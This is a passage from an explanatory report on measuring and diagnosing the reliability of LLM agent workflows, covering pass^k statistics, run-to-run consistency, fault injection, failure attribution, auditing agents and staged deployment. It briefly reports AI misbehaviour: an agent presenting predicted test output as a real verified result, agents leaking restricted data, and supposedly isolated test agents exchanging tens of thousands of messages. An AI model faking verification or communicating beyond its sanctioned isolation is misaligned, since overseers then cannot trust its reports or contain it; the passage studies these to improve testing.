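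The right measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes, so pass@5 is a fair measure of the agent's usefulness. A shop can't do this with refunds, because each attempt could send a payment. If the shop cares about getting the same kind of refund right every time, pass^k is more relevant.

Testers do not know $p$, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. Suppose a tester runs a task $m$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate these two estimates for each task and then average them over all the tasks:

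$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. The second formula gives the share of these groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 22%.

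Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives too high an answer on average, because the observed rate is uncertain. Here, that calculation is $0.8^5$, or 33%, which would be right if the tester knew the true success rate to be 80%.

On the programming tasks, DeepSWE-preview with the scaffold used in its training had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, a larger model, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% with the other scaffold. Of the tasks DeepSWE-preview solves in a typical round, it can therefore be expected to solve fewer than half five times in a row.

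These figures also show that about 73% of Devstral-2's tasks gave the same result in all five rounds, with 49.1% always succeeding and 23.8% always failing. For DeepSWE-preview, the share was about 63%. Yet the text of two runs typically differed within the first 1% of their length, so an early difference in wording is a poor sign that the outcome will differ.

### Steady totals, changing cases

Two runs can have almost the same number of successes but succeed on different cases. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, found this when they used GPT-5.4 to help select studies about the social meaning of gaze. The model read 1,131 titles and abstracts, split into 12 files with a separate conversation for each, and decided which studies deserved a full reading. The researchers then repeated the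 procedure with the same files and instructions.

| Decision | All records | Records later judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by both runs | 454 | 247 |
| Kept only by the first run | 39 | 14 |
| Kept only by the second run | 55 | 15 |
| Kept by neither | 583 | 40 |

The two runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 relevant studies that one run kept and the other discarded. A tester who only compared totals would have missed this, because the totals were similar. The first run kept 493 records, 261 of them relevant, and the second kept 509, 262 of them relevant.

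The researchers used a public chat service, and its provider may have changed something between the runs, so the disagreement may not all be due to chance. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the result. With either run alone, the researchers would have missed 14 or 15 relevant studies that the other run found.

Totals hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the number of successes is

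$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If a workflow has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 refund requests right, the standard deviation of the number it gets right per round is 4, so most totals will fall between 76 and 84. Two rounds would still disagree on 32 requests on average, because each request has a $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ chance of going right in one round and wrong in the other.

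Results can also vary from run to run when several agents share the work. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which three permanent agents plan and supervise a job and create temporary agents that write code. With the model DeepSeek-3.2 at temperature 0, the system answered 60, 60 and 64 of 100 database questions correctly in three rounds, an average of 61.3%. It answered 49 questions correctly in every round (a pass^3 of 49%), 22 in only some rounds and 29 in none. It therefore answered 71 questions correctly at least once (a pass@3 of 71%).

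Even between the two rounds that scored exactly 60, the system gained four correct answers in some categories of question and lost four in others, so the results of at least eight questions had changed.

Khurana calls the 78 questions that gave the same result three times "deterministic", which is too strong, because a question with an 80% chance of success would give the same result three times in a row 52% of the time. But the model clearly mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same system, only seven questions had results that changed between runs.

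Over five identical rounds of *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But 16 of the 32 situations tested passed a formal check in some rounds and failed it in others.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) puts consistency into a single number. Medical researchers and psychologists use it to check whether repeated measurements agree, and Mustahsan and colleagues propose it for agents. It divides the variation in results into differences between tasks, $\sigma_b^2$, and differences between runs of the same task, $\sigma_w^2$:

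$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

In the earlier example, the set with eight tasks that always succeed and two that always fail has an ICC of 1, because all the variation is between tasks. The set of ten tasks that each succeed 80% of the time has an ICC of 0, because the tasks do not differ from one another. Ten tasks that each succeed 99% of the time would also have an ICC of 0, even though each would succeed five times in a row 95% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues warn that a low ICC can mean that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty.

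One study ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times per question. The questions included a sample of 50 from FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents, and the 26 hardest in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two runs on the same question, one is right and the other wrong. This chance equals $2\sigma_w^2$ and is calculated from the published variances.

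| Questions | Model with search | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate but less consistent by either measure. However, much of the fall in ICC occurred because more of the questions were easy for GPT-5, so they differed less in difficulty. That change alone would have lowered the ICC to about 0.58.

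Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise in ICC from 0.304 to 0.629 on the hardest GAIA questions as a gain in consistency. But two runs of GPT-5 disagreed on these questions about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, which was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed. The ICC helps testers judge whether a set of questions separates easy from hard in a repeatable way, but the disagreement rate better shows whether tomorrow's run is likely to match today's.

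### Same tools, different arguments

A workflow can reach the same outcome by different routes, which matters to an auditor who has to confirm that every refund had an approval. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured routes by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences in route came from the models.

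To compare two routes, he counts the smallest number of tool calls that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence:

$$\text{similarity} = 1-\frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

If one run looks up the order, checks the card payments and asks for approval, while another skips the payment check, the runs differ by one edit and their similarity is $1 - 1/3 = 0.67$. Testers compare arguments step by step, dividing the number of name-and-value pairs that both calls share by the number of distinct pairs across the two calls. Two payment requests with the same order number but amounts of $180 and $240 share one of three distinct pairs, so they score 0.33.

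Averaged over all pairs of runs, the tool sequences scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents follow a stable procedure and vary the details. This is broadly plausible, but the size of the gap depends partly on the formulas. Changing one of two tools gives a score of 0.5, while changing one of two arguments gives 0.33. When two runs call different tools, the arguments of those calls also score zero, so a change of tool lowers both measures.

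In the conditions with the most stable tool sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Variation in arguments had no significant relation to correctness, but most differences in these tasks were harmless, such as another way of writing a date or a name. Arguments can still matter, for example when the amount of a refund changes. The link between stable sequences and success is partly built into the scoring, because a run that skipped a required tool counted as incorrect.

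The final replies matched word for word in less than 5% of cases, even when the tool calls were the same. An automatic test that requires identical text would therefore fail nearly every time. Checking the tool calls and the resulting records is more useful. Vague requests also reduced the consistency of arguments from 0.72 to 0.52, so a company may get steadier behaviour by writing clearer tasks.

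### When several agents interact

Most of this evidence comes from single agents or simple pipelines. With several agents, variation in one agent's output changes another's input. The billing agent faces a different task whenever the router writes a different note, and testing it repeatedly on the same note would not reveal the effect of those differences.

Timing also matters more with multiple agents. Two agents that pay from the same record may pass every test if one always finishes first. To find the race condition, a tester has to run them under realistic load, where the order can change, and compare the final record as well as the payments.

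Ma, Chen and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the same agents tended to interact each time, while the order of their calls varied. How developers arranged the agents often affected reproducibility more than the choice of model did. This is some of the most direct evidence on multi-agent systems, though it describes which agents interacted, and in what order, more than whether the outcome was right.

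It is less clear that adding agents makes outcomes vary more. *CodeTeam* (2026) says that multi-agent workflows can amplify variability, but it gives this as a reason for repeating its tests, not as a finding from them. *Maestro* (2026), a system of coordinated agents for writing mathematical proofs (unrelated to the testing tools of the same name), provides a counterexample. On one set of problems, its three rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol solved an average of 84.3 problems, and the worst solved 84, so the rounds were at most one problem apart. A plain agent with the same model averaged 66 and solved 70 in its best round, so its best and worst rounds were at least six problems apart.

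These totals can hide changes in individual problems. Software can also check a formal proof, whereas a refund workflow has no such check on whether $180 was the right amount. Extra agents may make outcomes more stable when they catch each other's mistakes, and less stable when they only pass differences along.

### How many runs does a claim need?

Suppose the shop repairs its refund form, tests it 20 times and gets $180 every time. A workflow that still failed in 10% of runs would pass that test 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The Wilson interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a failure rate $\hat{p}$ observed in $n$ runs, its limits are

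$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. If no run fails, the upper limit becomes

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{20+3.84} \approx 0.16$$

Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. Three of the repaired workflows in the EAIR experiments each had this result in 20 new runs.

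The table shows this limit for other numbers of runs, together with the chance of noticing that a task is unstable at all.

| Runs of one task | Chance that a task with 80% success shows both a success and a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 56% |
| 5 | 67% | 43% |
| 10 | 89% | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 16% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 3.7% |

A tester needs 381 runs without a failure to bring the upper limit below 1%. Published claims of stability often rest on far fewer. *ARIA* (2026), which tests infotainment systems, reports "perfect stability" for three of its six scenarios after each gave the same result in all five runs. A scenario that gives a different result a fifth of the time could easily produce five matching runs. Short scenarios were more stable than long ones, which makes sense because they have fewer points where runs can diverge, but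 six scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern.

Comparing two versions of a workflow takes more runs than most people would guess. If the standard deviation between rounds is $\sigma$ and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

rounds. For the median deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, this gives nine rounds per version to detect a gain of two points and 36 to detect a gain of one. Each of those rounds contains 500 tasks. A shop with 50 similar test requests would have a deviation about three times as large and would need roughly 90 rounds to detect the two-point gain.

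A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that two versions are equally good. When the confidence interval for one comparison included zero, *CodeTeam* rightly called the result inconclusive rather than equivalent. *ORAgentBench* (2026) takes similar care, presenting the standard deviation across its three rounds only as a description of those rounds.

With a limited budget, the tester also has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. For $n$ tasks with $T$ runs each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average score as

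$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

Adding repeats shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. If results vary much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each, which makes it the better plan for estimating average success. But four runs give little information about any one task, so a company worried about a particular kind of refund should repeat that refund many times.

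### Runs that influence each other

These calculations assume that runs are independent, meaning that once the success rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Runs may not be independent if an agent reads a memory file or customer record that an earlier run changed. They are also not independent if software stores the answer from the first run and returns it in the other 19, which would make the results look perfectly stable even though the model had answered only once.

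In an extreme case from July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Even a modest connection between runs can make a large test worth much less. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

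$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, 20 runs are worth about four, and if none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 50% instead of 16%.

A tester should restore the same records, memory and budgets before every run, turn off stored answers and give each run its own workspace. Spreading the runs over several days helps show whether the results depend on how busy the server is. When comparing two versions, the tester should alternate between them, because otherwise a change made by the model's provider partway through testing could look like an improvement in the workflow.

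## How can testers provoke a failure and find its cause?

Repeated runs show how often the refund workflow fails, but not why. To find the cause, a tester has to check each part separately, deliberately change the conditions, and work backwards from any failure.

### A test sequence for the refund workflow

The tester starts by writing down what the whole workflow must do. In the grinder case, the customer should receive $180, refunds and credits should total no more than $240, the policy agent should approve the refund before the payment agent sends it, and the customer record should match the card system. The tester should also require that valid refunds go through, because a workflow that paid nothing would still stay within the $240 limit.

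Compiling this list can take a while. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for automatically testing multi-agent systems, points out that developers usually spread such definitions over prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. The shop's $500 limit might appear only in the policy agent's prompt.

Next, the tester checks each agent alone. The tester might give the policy agent forms for items delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago, and for refunds just below and just above $500. These tests take little effort and catch ordinary mistakes, but every agent in the grinder case would pass them.

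The tester checks the hand-offs next, by listing what the receiving agent needs and comparing the list with what arrives. The tester can also write a complete version of the hand-off and give the receiving agent both that and the sender's version. Suppose the policy agent wrongly approves $240 on the billing agent's form. If it approves $180 on the complete form, the hand-off is the problem, but if it still approves $240, the problem is in the policy agent.

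The tester then runs the whole workflow on copies of the shop's records, with a simulated card system, so that mistakes do no harm. The tester should take the amount paid from that system's ledger, since the payment agent's report could be wrong.

Once ordinary cases work, the tester changes one thing at a time. The examples below assume the shop has added a store-credit field to its form.

| Change | Example | What should stay the same | What to record |
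|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The customer asks for "my money back" instead of a refund | Payment of $180, with approval | The router's choice and its note |
| Agent order | The chat run reads the record before the email run does | Total of $240 in refunds and credits | The time of every read, reservation and payment |
| Model | The policy agent runs on another company's model | Payment of $180, with approval | The model version and each agent's decision |
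| Deadline | The agents have five minutes to close the case | The amount and all required checks | Which checks the agents skipped |
| Missing field | The form arrives without the credit figure | No payment until someone supplies it | Whether the policy agent asked, guessed or went ahead |
| False upstream fact | The form gives earlier credits as $0 | No payment above $180 | Which agents repeated the figure and which one questioned it |
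| Failed tool | The card system pays but sends no confirmation | One payment of $180 | Every payment request and the ledger |

The first four changes should not affect the outcome. The others may make a normal refund impossible. In that case, the workflow can pause and ask a person, as long as it doesn't break the rules.

When a tester changes several things at once, it is hard to tell which change caused the result, as happened when Ma and colleagues put three kinds of pressure on their service agents together. But some failures need two conditions, such as a missing field and a short deadline, so testers also need to try pairs of changes. Seven changes make 21 pairs, and a tester with limited time would start with those most likely to occur together in practice.

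The unchanged workflow needs testing alongside each changed version, with enough runs of both to rule out chance.

### Planting errors on purpose

The last three rows of the table describe fault injection, in which testers deliberately insert an error to see whether it spreads, is caught or is repaired. Engineers used it on computer systems long before AI agents existed. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The shop might wait months for its card system to lose a confirmation, but testers can make a simulated card system lose one on the first run.

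The tester still has to decide which faults to plant. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests two sources. The tester can use a published list of failure types, such as MAST, as templates for altering correct messages from a clean run. The tester can also replay failures recorded in earlier trials.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that automates some of this work. It plants faults in model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, then saves matching traces of the normal and faulty runs. The user still has to compare the traces.

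In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in three multi-agent systems. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables; one of its agents judges the answers and sends bad ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents work together to buy products in a simulated online shop. The researchers ran each system with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3.

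They planted the faults in three ways:

- They changed prompts, for example by giving one agent two conflicting roles.
- They rewrote an agent's output before it reached its destination, for example by turning an order for a silk scarf into one for wool socks.
- They changed the delivery of messages without changing the text, for example by delivering the same message three times.

To measure the damage, the researchers counted how many tasks a system could still complete, out of those it had completed without a fault:

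$$RS_f = \frac{\text{tasks completed with fault } f}{\text{tasks completed without a fault}}$$

The table shows this robustness score for some of the most damaging faults.

| Fault | MetaGPT, DeepSeek-V3 | MetaGPT, GPT-5 | Table-Critic, DeepSeek-V3 | Table-Critic, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that the agents cannot carry out | 44% | 56% | Above 89% | Above 89% |
| Confused roles | 24% | 32% | 91% | 79% |
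| An order to trust another agent, whose output contains errors | 0% | 0% | 71% | 6% |

Repeated and misdirected messages did little harm. MetaGPT scored above 93% under all of these faults because its software filters out duplicates and irrelevant messages before an agent reads them.

GPT-5's 6% in Table-Critic is surprising. The researchers had told the judging agent to accept another agent's answers without checking them, then planted errors in the other agent's reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed and caught them. Companies normally want their agents to follow instructions, so this is a poor reason to choose a less obedient model. But the result shows that a stronger model will not make up for a bad instruction, and may carry it out more faithfully.

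Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's better scores than MetaGPT's to its cycle of judging and correcting. The cycle probably helped, but Table-Critic answered questions about tables while MetaGPT wrote code, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the design.

Scores were also very low, at most 14% for MetaGPT and 17% to 41% for Table-Critic, when the researchers made the user's request vague or contradictory. These scores are harder to interpret because an agent could fail despite acting reasonably. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately", and an agent that sorted by date would fail. The best response would be to ask what the user wanted, but some systems gave their agents no way to ask.

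The study also recorded whether a system detected each fault, repaired it and then completed the task. With DeepSeek-V3, MetaGPT detected and repaired every wrong choice of tool, yet it completed only 72% of those tasks. A tester who stopped checking after the repair would have overestimated how well the system had recovered.

Chance also affects these scores, because each result comes from one attempt per task. Camel completed only about a third of its tasks when no fault was planted. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the same tasks might have failed on a second attempt, even without a planted fault.

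### Why the visible error may not be the cause

In the original grinder case, the error becomes visible when the payment agent sends $240, but the $60 credit was lost at the first hand-off.

A trace can also contain errors that don't affect the outcome. *MASIF* (2026) examines how multi-agent systems recover from errors during a run. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8% of cases, and a peer agent compensated for the error in only 1.4%. Many of the remaining errors were trivial. An investigator who blamed the first error in a trace would therefore often choose one that had done no harm.

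Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$ of a failed run $\tau$. If replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed, the mistake is a decisive error. If $Z = 1$ stands for failure and $Z = 0$ for success, the condition is

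$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

where $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the corrected run. If a run has several decisive errors, the researchers choose the earliest.

Any one of several corrections could have fixed the grinder refund. The payment agent could have sent $180, the policy agent could have approved $180, or the router could have passed on the customer's whole message. Testers applying the rule would probably select the router's note, because it came first. But the router had followed its instructions, and rewriting one note would not protect the next customer. A lasting repair would change the form, which is not a step in the run. The rule helps testers find where a run could have been corrected, but the designer still has to ask why that step went wrong.

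### Can a model find the decisive error?

Reading traces takes people a long time. For the Who&When collection, Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The experts spent 84 hours, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could find the decisive mistake in a log. They had it read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a decisive mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table gives the accuracy of each method, averaged over two kinds of system, when GPT-4o was and was not given the correct answer to the original task.

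| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's main results are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent that caused a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, but these come from different methods. The step accuracy was barely better than chance, and it fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

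Although many of the individual diagnoses were wrong, all three methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the hand-built system the researchers examined. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to work on first.

These models are old by late 2026, and newer tests use different data. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew where the failure began without asking an expert. *Aegis* uses planted errors to build a collection of 9,533 labelled runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests attribution only on the multi-agent runs in Who&When Pro, because results on the single-agent runs are already close to the maximum. Planted errors may be easier to recognise than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

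Experts don't always agree on which mistake caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 failures. Their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on software tasks, which averaged 120 steps. Both figures are Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two people. When people disagree about the cause, a model may lose points for a reasonable answer.

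A model can also score well without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis in which always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. The same strategy did little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by rerunning them.

### Replaying from a saved step

Testers can check a diagnosis more directly by restoring the workflow to its state just before the suspected step, replacing that one action and letting the agents continue. In a multi-agent workflow, that state includes every agent's history, the shared records and any undelivered messages.

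Canale and Soulis used this method to compare how well models diagnose failures. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where a single agent handles late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy stored alongside the current one. The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that action five times.

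Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help, so the researchers also restored the same step five times and repeated the agent's original action. They call this a placebo, after the dummy pill in a medical trial. The score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ at step $t$ is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if attempt $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the replacement works four times out of five and the original action works once, the diagnosis scores 60 percentage points.

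The researchers tested 13 recent models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, averaging 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so blaming the last step was no longer an advantage.

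This is much better evidence than agreement with a label, because the diagnosis has to change the outcome. But it doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause. For example, sending $180 instead of $240 at the last step would correct the grinder refund without revealing anything about the form. The method also allows only one replacement, so it cannot confirm a diagnosis that requires two corrections.

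Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs as they happened. Each model could replace one action before it took effect, but did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. It scored 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene live on the same runs. A company should therefore not assume that a model that explains failures well will also be good at preventing them.

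All of this depends on restoring the earlier state. Canale and Soulis could restore that exact state because their shop was a simulation that always responded the same way. A real shop cannot take back an email that a customer has read, so its testers would have to replay the case on copies of its systems.

A tester can also replay a run without proposing a correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that has the agent repeat its choice of action at one step several times, then measures how much the outcomes change to show how much that step mattered. The method can also divide responsibility among steps that cause a failure together, but the evidence for it so far comes from artificial cases with known causes.

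### An auditor that has to cite its evidence

Ma and colleagues built an auditing agent for their simulated workplaces. It reads a run's trace along with the company's policies, permissions and documents, but gets no hint about which failure the researchers were testing for. For each problem, it must name the place where agents or records met, trace how the problem developed, state the damage and cite steps from the trace as evidence. Software checks that the cited steps exist, and a separate assessment checks whether they support the claim.

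The researchers gave the auditor 100 traces, 44 of which contained a planted failure. They repeated the test with other models and with a plain prompt that allowed a free-text answer.

| Auditor | Planted failures flagged | Other traces flagged | Findings that cited real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full procedure | 44 of 44 | 33 of 56 | 80 of 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain prompt | 43 of 44 | 42 of 56 | 42 of 87 |
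| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full procedure | 44 of 44 | 28 of 56 | 83 of 85 |
| Kimi K2.6, full procedure | 41 of 44 | 22 of 56 | 70 of 73 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, full procedure | 18 of 44 | 10 of 56 | 21 of 28 |

The procedure hardly affected how many planted failures GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, since it missed only one with the plain prompt. The procedure's main benefit was that a person could look up the evidence. However, a citation counts as real in this table if it points to a recorded step, even one that doesn't support the claim. The procedure also doesn't make a weak auditor good, as Grok's 18 of 44 shows.

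The auditor found all 44 planted failures, but this is less impressive because it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 traces. Some of those reports may be correct, since the runs could contain failures that nobody planted, but they all take time to check. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 runs contained the failure it was looking for, and the auditor flagged runs at the same rates as in the test. It would flag all 50 and about 560 of the other 950, so only about one flagged run in twelve would contain that failure.

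Ma and colleagues also ran the auditor on 100 of the traces collected for MAST, and it reported 29 problems. In one case, an agent could not run a test because a software library was missing, so it described the output it expected. The planning agent treated this prediction as a real result and declared the repair verified.

### Repairing the workflow and testing it again

In the next stage, a repair agent used the auditor's findings to change the workflow, and a reviewing agent approved the changes or sent them back. In the workplace where specialists had leaked restricted data, the repaired workflow attached the original requester's permissions to the delegated request. In 20 new runs, the specialists answered every question and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have.

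Across all five workplaces, the original failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs. The researchers had deliberately included 44 failures among the traces for the audit, so the results do not show a fall in the failure rate from 44% to 3%. They also tested each repair in only 20 runs, with one model.

All three remaining failures came from the discount workplace, where the failure rate was 15% after the repair (3 of 20 runs), compared with 25% in the main experiment. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that this repair works is weak.

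When the auditor examined the new runs, it raised 30 other findings. On closer review, 14 were related risks, 14 were operational failures and two were leads without enough evidence. Some of these problems may have existed before the repairs, but a test that looked only for the original failure would have missed them. The shop would make the same mistake if it added a credit field to its form and then checked only that the next grinder refund comes to $180.

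### From simulation to real customers

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that possible harm increases only gradually. They also recommend combining different kinds of evidence, such as simulations, records of real behaviour, comparisons with a suitable baseline and attempts to break the system.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
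| Simulated customers and payments | Whether known faults break the requirements | How often those faults occur in real use, or problems nobody thought to simulate |
| Past refund requests, with payments switched off | How the workflow handles the shop's usual mix of cases, compared with what staff decided | How customers would have replied to the agents |
| New requests, with a person approving every payment | Whether the workflow copes with current customers and live records | What happens when nobody checks, or when the approver stops reading carefully |
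| Small automatic refunds for a few customers | What the agents do with real money and no prior approval | Rare failures, large refunds and the effects of heavy use |

Even the last stage can miss a serious problem. If one refund in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a trial with 500 refunds has about a 78% chance of finishing without one such failure. After the trial, the shop still needs spending limits and a way to stop the workflow. It should also keep adding new failures to its simulated tests, because a later change to a prompt or a model could bring them back.

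### When nobody holds the whole trace

Reid and colleagues limit this advice to agents that one organisation controls. Suppose the shop's billing agent asks a courier company's agent when the grinder arrived. The courier's agent gives the wrong date, and the shop refuses a valid refund. The shop's trace contains the question and the answer, but only the courier's records show whether its agent misread a scan, looked up another parcel or made up the date.

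The shop can still establish that the wrong date came from outside, and it can replay its own part of the run with a corrected answer to confirm that the refund would then go through. But it cannot restore the courier's system to its earlier state, and asking the same question again proves little, because the courier may since have changed its data or its model.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines teams whose agents act for different parties and keep their information private. Some of its failure types have no counterpart in MAST, which is based on systems with a shared workspace. For example, an agent may never discover that another party's agent can do what it needs. Neither party's log would contain an error, because the first agent never sent a request.

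Companies that connect their agents can prepare for such investigations by putting a common case number on every message, keeping exact copies of what they send and receive, and agreeing how long to store the private records behind each answer. Each answer should also include its source, such as "delivery scan, 3 May, 14:10". If the companies will not show each other their private records, they could appoint an outside investigator who may read both. Without some agreement of this kind, the shop must rely on the courier to find out why an answer was wrong, even when the shop can show that it was.

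## When is dividing the work among agents worth the risk?

Dividing work among several agents is worth the extra hand-offs only if they do the job better, faster or more safely than one agent would. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared one agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, workers under an orchestrator that also checked their results, peers that discussed the job over three rounds, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also message each other. Most groups had three working agents. The tests covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

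The table shows each set's best and worst group, with the change in success compared with one agent.

| Task set | One agent's success | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Searching many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
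| Working at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. In Minecraft, independent agents lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average relative change across all groups and task sets was −0.3%.

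The two extremes differ mainly in whether the job divides into parts. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent searched one source after another and covered less. But making a stone wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The group assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and another to the crafting. The first two weren't needed, because the lookup is instant and every agent could see the inventory.

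Kim and colleagues gave all the arrangements the same tools and the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. But orchestrated groups must have used about three times as many tokens in total as single agents, because they succeeded about as often over all the tasks (46.3% and 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token.

### Does adding agents backfire above 45%?

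Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results. Leaving out its smaller terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

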